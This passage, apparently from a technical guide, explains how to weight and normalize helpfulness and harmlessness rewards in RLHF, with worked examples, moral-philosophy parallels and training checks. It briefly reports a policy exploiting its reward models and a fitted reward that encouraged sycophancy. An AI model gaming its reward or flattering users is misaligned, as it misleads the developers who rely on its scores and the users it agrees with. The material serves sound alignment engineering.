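| A | 6 | −1 | 5.0 | −0.08 | 3 | −1.34 |
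| B | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.26 | 3 | −0.95 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 4 | −1.29 |
| D | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 2 | −2.10 |
| Winner | | | A | C | C | B |

Within this group, helpfulness has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, and harmlessness has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.77. C's z-scores add up to (2 − 3)/1.87 + (1 − 0.3)/0.77, or 0.37. The ranks give a response one point for each response below it, so C gets 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The log-sigmoids use reference scores of 2.5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. B is 0.5 above both references and gets 2 × log σ(0.5) = −0.95, while A's harmlessness term alone is −1.31.

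The scores have variances of 3.5 and 0.595 and a covariance of −1.35, so the raw sum has a variance of 1.395. Harmlessness's share of that variance is (0.595 − 1.35)/1.395, or −54%. In this group, the raw sum pushes harmlessness down even though both rewards have the same weight.

Going from A to B loses 3 points of helpfulness and gains 1.5 points of harmlessness. Going from B to C loses 1 and gains 0.5. Both steps lose two points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness gained, so a weighted sum ranks A first if a point of harmlessness is worth less than two points of helpfulness, and C first if it is worth more. No weights put B alone in first place. The log-sigmoid can rank B first because it is not linear. The z-scores rank C first because they make a point of harmlessness worth 1.87/0.77 = 2.43 points of helpfulness.

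The figure of 2.43 depends on which responses the policy happened to sample, and nobody chose it. If the policy also samples a dangerous answer E, which scores 3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the standard deviations become 1.67 and 1.85, and a point of harmlessness is worth only 0.90 points of helpfulness. A now has the highest combined reward, so one dangerous sample has made training favour the least harmless of the original four responses. Counting one standard deviation of each reward equally is itself a choice of weights. Even when the standard deviations come from a fixed dataset, the relative weight of the two rewards depends on the prompts and on the model that wrote the responses.

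### The same dispute in moral philosophy

Economists face this problem when they add up different people's utilities, and philosophers face it when they are unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) considers someone who wants to average the values that several moral theories assign to each option, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Each theory's values have an arbitrary unit, so the average is meaningless without a common scale.

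They tentatively recommend dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, which they say gives equally probable theories equal influence. One of their arguments is geometric. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, and a theory's distance from the nearest such indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation. This argument relies on Euclidean distance. Other measures of distance lead to equalizing the theories' ranges or mean absolute deviations instead.

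They reject equal ranges because of cases like this one. Someone is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Equal ranges make a lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so even at 1% confidence, the ban on lying outweighs the life that could be saved by lying to a murderer at the door. Min-max scaling can distort rewards in the same way. If one terrible answer sets the bottom of the harmlessness range, the gap between a polite answer and a rude one may shrink to 0.05, while failing a 0-or-1 format check still lowers the score by 1.

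MacAskill and colleagues also prefer one scale for all decisions, which corresponds to using dataset statistics, to a separate scale for each, which corresponds to within-group normalization. Separate scales ignore that a decision can matter a lot under one theory and little under another. They can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally weighted rewards rank the answers X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. In groups of two, normalization gives each reward an equal vote, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

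Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that separate scales can lead to a plan that is worse by every theory's standards. In his example, a person who is evenly split between two theories is about to hear an argument for one of them. Whichever theory it supports, that theory's preferred option is worth 5 by its own standards and 1 by the other's, while the alternative is worth 4 by both. Normalization hides the difference between the gain of 1 by one theory's standards and the loss of 3 by the other's, so the person follows the newly favoured theory. If the argument raises confidence in that theory to 55%, this plan has an expected value in advance of 3.2 by each theory's standards, compared with 4 for always choosing the alternative. Range normalization and Borda counts fail in the same way.

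Within-group normalization can cause the same loss in RLHF. Suppose that on one prompt, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 4 and harmlessness a standard deviation of 1. An answer that is 3 points less helpful and 1 point more harmless than its rival wins, because −0.75 + 1 is positive. On another prompt, the standard deviations are swapped, and an answer that is 1 point more helpful and 3 points less harmless wins. Over the two prompts, training favours answers that score a total of 2 points lower on each reward than their rivals. No fixed positive weights on the raw scores would favour both answers.

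A single scale is also difficult to set because someone has to choose which options to compute it from. MacAskill and colleagues weight all possible options by the decision-maker's original beliefs about them. Gustafsson objects that a person's past beliefs should not determine what they ought to do now. An RLHF developer can at least specify the distribution, such as the starting model's responses to the training prompts, but there is no obvious reason why that distribution should determine how much harmlessness should count.

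In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested variance normalization on simulated agents facing trolley problems, in which diverting a runaway trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms several. They averaged the variance over all the situations an agent encountered. They added a "doomsday" option with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under a duty-based theory. It was never the best option under either theory, but in many cases adding it made the agent stop diverting the trolley. The new option had increased the variance of the utilitarian values more than that of the duty-based values, which reduced utilitarianism's influence on all the other choices, just as answer E reduced the influence of harmlessness.

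Ecoffet and Lehman connect this failure to Arrow's theorem in voting theory. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on the same problem, says that no normalization can at once respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one theory all the power, and ignore irrelevant options. An exchange rate chosen in advance avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the options. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest getting one by asking people for values directly or inferring it from what they would do.

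### Asking people for exchange rates

Parnell and Trainor (2009) explain that a weight depends on both the importance of an objective and the range over which it varies, but many analysts consider only importance. Asking "How important is harmlessness?" is therefore a poor way to start. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, gives the example of safety, which people may weight very highly because of its name, even if the safest and least safe options hardly differ.

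The guide recommends swing weighting, which asks people to compare specific improvements. For RLHF, the developer could pick a realistic bad response and a realistic good one for each objective. Suppose the improvement from bad to good is from 0 to 4 on the helpfulness model and from −1 to 1 on the harmlessness model. People imagine a response that is bad in both ways and say which improvement they would make first. That improvement gets a rating of 100, and they rate the other relative to it. If harmlessness gets 100 and helpfulness gets 60, the weights per raw point are

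$$\text{harmlessness: } \frac{100}{2} = 50, \qquad \text{helpfulness: } \frac{60}{4} = 15$$

One point of harmlessness then offsets 3.3 points of helpfulness, so weights that sum to one are 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.23 for helpfulness. With these weights, C has the highest combined reward in the four-response example. If people had given the ratings the other way round, one point of harmlessness would offset only 1.2 points of helpfulness, and A would have the highest combined reward.

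The bad and good responses must stay the same for every prompt. If they were the worst and best samples in each group, the ratings would mean something different for each group. People should also read the responses instead of comparing scores, since a 2-point gap means little to anyone who hasn't seen examples of it.

A developer can also look for pairs of answers that people like equally. If one answer is 3 points more helpful and the other is 1 point more harmless, then a point of harmlessness is worth three points of helpfulness. Repeating this on different prompts tests whether one exchange rate is enough. People may give up a lot of helpfulness to fix a dangerous answer but very little to make a safe answer slightly safer, in which case each reward needs a nonlinear function instead of a fixed weight.

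The Government Analysis Function describes how to draw such a curve from people's answers. People first identify the score that is halfway in value between the worst and best levels, then divide each half in the same way. In its example of a crisis service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls per hour adds 50 points of value, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Using the log-sigmoid means assuming a curve of this general kind instead of measuring it.

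Sometimes people refuse to give a rate for trading one reward against another because "it depends" on something else. The guide advises taking this answer seriously, because it may mean that no sum of the rewards will fit their preferences, even if each reward is first transformed by its own curve. For example, clear writing may be worth a lot in a correct answer and nothing in a false one. In that case, the developer should redefine the objectives or make one reward conditional on another.

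### Fitting weights to overall choices

Many people find it easier to say which of two responses is better overall. A developer can collect such choices and fit the weights by logistic regression:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k v_k\,\big[r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

The fitted $v_k$ are weights on raw scores. Doubling one reward model's scores halves its fitted weight, so fitting the weights corrects mismatched scales without separate normalization. Each prompt's arbitrary zero point also cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. Only the ratios between the weights express the trade-off, because their overall size also reflects how consistently people choose.

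The pairs have to trade one reward against another in different proportions. Choices among A, B and C can only show whether a point of harmlessness is worth more or less than two points of helpfulness. Shen and colleagues infer a person's reward weights from pairwise choices, and they point out that the precision of the weights depends on more than the number of comparisons. Their method starts from equal expected weights and reports the remaining uncertainty. In simulations that matched its assumptions, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25.

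Accurate weights do not guarantee a better model. Shen and colleagues used their weights to merge models that had each been trained on one reward, not for reinforcement learning. With 100 choices per simulated user, the merged models beat an equal-weight merge on radiology summaries in 91.7% of the comparisons that had a winner, but on stories in only 64.3%.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights for training with PPO at OpenAI. They kept an existing helpfulness reward model and added a set of safety features:

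$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response is true, for example that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. To fit the weights, the team generated responses whose ranking was known. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, which ranked above an answer with forbidden content. The fit applied a penalty whenever the total reward of a better response did not exceed that of a worse one by a margin. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the safety weights had to be large enough to outweigh it.

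The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safe behaviour and not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. Weights fitted this way are specific to one reward model, so the old safety weights may be too small if a developer replaces the helpfulness model with one whose scores spread twice as widely.

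Weights fitted to judges' rankings also reproduce the judges' faults. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and fitted their weights to rankings produced by language models. The fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user had stated. Penalizing sycophancy instead made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

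Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights for only 89 of the criteria, because many of the others rarely or never came up in their samples and the rankings contained little information about them. Similarly, a low fitted weight on a rare but dangerous behaviour may only mean that the dataset contained few examples of it, so it is better to set such weights by hand.

Another approach sets the weights without asking anyone about trade-offs. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rated responses on ten safety rules and gave less weight to rules whose ratings had higher entropy, meaning that they were spread more evenly over the scale. On one dataset, a rule's entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with its accuracy at predicting human preferences. But a more accurate rule isn't necessarily more important, and entropy is an unreliable guide even to accuracy. Evenly spread ratings can rank responses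 perfectly. A rule that gives every response the same rating can't rank them at all, yet it gets the highest weight because its entropy is zero.

### Sweeping the weights

However the weights were chosen, the developer should train with several sets and compare the models. A reasonable sweep tries the exchange rate that people stated, along with a quarter, half, double and four times that rate. The runs should use the same prompts and end at similar distances from the starting model. Judges not used in training should score each objective separately.

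Gaebler and colleagues followed much of this plan with three open models. They changed selected weights while keeping the prompts, candidate responses and training procedure the same, then fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring candidate for every prompt. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. In another sweep, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. A separate model judged the resulting answers to be more conservative, even on topics left out of training. Selecting from a fixed set of candidates gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the reward than reinforcement learning does, so the same weights might work less predictably in reinforcement learning.

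The developer can first compare weights without training, which takes less compute. They sample perhaps 16 responses per prompt, pick the best one under each set of weights and have the outside judges score the selected responses. This eliminates clearly bad weights, but it cannot show how easily training will improve each reward. In GDPO's experiments, for example, halving the weight of an easy length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit.

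The prompts used to choose weights should differ from those used to report results. *ENCORE* warns that searching for weights on the benchmark risks leaking test data into the method, and that learned weights often need recalibrating for each new dataset.

### Checks before and during training

Some errors are visible before training starts. The developer can save one batch of scores and run it through the normalization code several times:

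- Adding 10 to one reward for every response to a prompt should leave the advantages unchanged if the code subtracts a per-prompt baseline from that reward.
- Doubling one reward model's raw scores and recomputing its statistics should also leave them unchanged, if the code divides that reward by its standard deviation.
- Doubling one nominal weight should change the advantages in groups where several rewards vary. If it doesn't, the code is probably applying the weight before normalizing that reward.

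During training, the following order works well, because each check helps to explain the next.

1. Log each raw reward separately, before any weighting, centring or clipping, together with its prompt.
2. Compute variance shares after subtracting each prompt's mean, and average them over a few hundred groups. A single group of four is too noisy to act on. A small share can be deliberate, but a negative share always deserves a look.
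3. Compute within-prompt correlations between the rewards, and between each reward and the final advantage. Include response length even if no reward mentions it.
4. Count the groups in which each reward varies. For a reward model, count only groups whose standard deviation exceeds the level of noise.
5. Plot each reward's mean and within-prompt standard deviation over time. If the code updates its divisors, plot the resulting weights on the raw scores too.
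6. Test each objective on held-out prompts with outside judges. For harmlessness, report the rate of serious failures as well as the average, which can improve while the worst answers stay just as common.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The combined reward rises while one raw reward falls | That reward has a small or negative variance share | Compare the actual exchange rate with the intended one and adjust the weights |
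| Changing a weight has little effect | Only one reward varies in many groups, or normalization cancels the weight | Make the easy reward conditional, or apply weights after normalizing |
| Tiny score differences decide some updates | The code divides by a very small group standard deviation | Use a fixed divisor or set a floor |
| The balance shifts although the weights are constant | The spreads have changed, or the code is updating its statistics | Freeze the statistics and change the weights deliberately |
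| A lightly weighted reward falls after decorrelation | Its weight on the raw score has become negative | Remove the decorrelation or merge near-duplicate rewards |
| All raw rewards rise but outside judges see worse answers | The policy is exploiting the reward models | Strengthen the KL penalty, bound the rewards or retrain the reward models |
| A rare failure persists | Few groups contain both good and bad examples of it | Add prompts that provoke it, or sample larger groups |

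### When a weighted sum is the wrong tool

A weighted sum lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which is wrong for a hard safety limit, such as never giving instructions for a weapon. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum on a criterion and removing the options that miss it before scoring the rest. In the four-response example, a minimum harmlessness score of 0 removes A, and B then has the highest raw sum. The Government Analysis Function's guide also mentions lexicographic methods, which compare options on the most important criterion first and use the others only to break ties.

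In training, a conditional reward can enforce a minimum standard of harmlessness, as long as every failing response gets a lower reward than any passing one. The pass/fail test should be a classifier with a known error rate or a comparison with a reference response, not a threshold on raw scores. If all the responses in a group fail, a graded harmlessness score can still give the least harmful one a higher reward than the others.

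To limit how often something happens, the developer can set the acceptable rate and adjust the weight during training, instead of choosing the weight directly. For example, if at most one answer in a thousand may be dangerous, the developer can maximize helpfulness subject to that limit, raising the weight on harmlessness when the measured rate of dangerous answers is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below.

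A penalty makes violations rarer but can't rule them out. At $\beta = 0.5$, a 5-point penalty divides a response's odds under the optimal policy by about 22,000, and real training may reduce them by less. If a limit must hold for every answer, the developer also needs a filter that checks responses before users see them.
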